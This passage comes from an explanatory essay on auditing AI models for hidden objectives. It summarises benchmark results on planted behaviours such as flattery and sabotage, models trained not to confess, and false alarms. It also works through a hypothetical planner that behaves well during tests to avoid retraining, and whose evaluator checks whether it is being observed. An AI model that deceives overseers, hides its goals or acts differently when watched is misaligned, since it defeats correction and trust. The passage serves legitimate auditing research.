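*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and trained the models not to confess using two methods. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chatted with each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded if any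 guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many automatically written openings for its answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

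Tools that read or alter activations raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools made the investigator slightly worse. Noisy tools sometimes distracted it. For example, models with altered activations often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up the false leads.

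These rankings have already shifted. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a 59% success rate on the same benchmark for models given extra training to describe their own learned behaviour, compared with 44% for the best tool that used internals. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that, on the models that learned from documents, a better way of altering activations for honesty found the planted behaviour in 83% to 91% of cases, compared with 35% to 39% for the original honesty tool. The poor result for honesty in the table therefore reflects one version of the tool, not methods that use internals in general.

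An audit should also clear benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined five models. The pair identified the three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two benign ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage, which made the test easier.

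False alarms can be common. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor examined an ordinary Llama model with no planted behaviour, using a prompt that forbade the model to deny having a goal. The auditor correctly concluded only 8% of the time that nothing was hidden. It usually reported that the model wanted to maximise user engagement, a goal the model had made up. Under two other prompts, the auditor was correct about half the time. An overseer who reads a target from an evaluator should also test the whole procedure on an agent that has no such target.

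### What planted objectives can't test

Researchers who plant an objective in a model know the right answer, but an overseer of a real system never does. However, planting the objective may leave clues. Anthropic points out that in a real case there may be no small set of documents that explains the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, so a target that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be harder to find.

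How easily an investigator finds a planted behaviour also depends on how the model talks. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted biases in medical reasoning. The more often a model mentioned its bias, the more often an auditor without access to the model's internals found it (correlation 0.79). *AuditBench*'s models learned the same behaviours in different ways, and average success across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with natural ones.

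A model may barely show the behaviour planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the *AuditBench* models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, there may have been little to find.

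The main limitation for this method is that most of these behaviours are habits, such as flattering the user, which a model can have without comparing outcomes. Finding such a habit therefore doesn't test whether anyone can locate an evaluator and search it. A better test would use planners trained towards different objects in the same mazes and ask an overseer to name each planner's target from its internals alone. Even then, the test's designer would know the targets only from training and behaviour, and couldn't be sure that a planner had an evaluator without using the tools the test is meant to assess.

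### Agents with an intermediate aim

An agent may pursue one thing now because it leads to another later. Langosco and colleagues built a maze game with keys and chests, in which the only reward comes from opening chests and each chest uses up a key. In training, chests outnumbered keys two to one. When they reversed the ratio, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Its behaviour in training couldn't show whether it sought keys as a means or for their own sake, because both aims lead to the same choices when keys are scarce.

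A deceptive agent creates this ambiguity deliberately. Suppose a planner wants gems and expects its developers to retrain it if it goes for a gem during testing. If it goes to the star instead, it expects them to release it, after which it can collect ten gems. Its evaluator counts gems over the whole period:

| Outcome | Star reached in the test | Total gems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes the gem and is retrained | No | 1 | 1 |
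| It goes to the star and is released | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Constructed by the overseer | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Constructed by the overseer | No | 10 | 10 |

The planner goes to the star in every test, so a probe trained on these tests, or a person who only watches, would identify the star as the planner's target. An overseer with access to the evaluator can feed it the last two outcomes, which never occur. The score depends on the gems but not on the star, so the star must be a means. Inspecting the evaluator can therefore, in principle, avoid this mistake.

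In practice it may not, because the overseer first has to recognise the evaluator. One check is whether a candidate ranks outcomes in the same order as the agent's choices. If the overseer describes outcomes only up to the end of the test, the true evaluator fails this check, because it scores the gem above the star but the agent chooses the star. A subnetwork that scores closeness to the star passes. The agent might well contain one, because a search that breaks a problem into parts needs some way to score progress on the current part. The overseer would then have found a real evaluator, but one that scores progress towards the intermediate aim.

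The same thing can happen if the planner looks ahead only to the end of the test and relies on a learned value function for everything after it. Reaching the star would have a high value because gems usually follow. To detect this, the overseer would have to work out which later rewards the value reflects, and the agent's behaviour in tests doesn't reveal that.

The evaluator might also have an input that indicates whether the agent is being observed, and score closeness to the star during tests and closeness to the gem otherwise. A search would find both targets if it varied this input, but only the star if it held the input at its usual value. The overseer therefore needs to know that the input exists and what it represents. Researchers have also shown that people can build networks that mislead inspection tools, so an overseer can't treat a reassuring result as proof when the agent, or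 whoever trained it, had a reason to hide its target.
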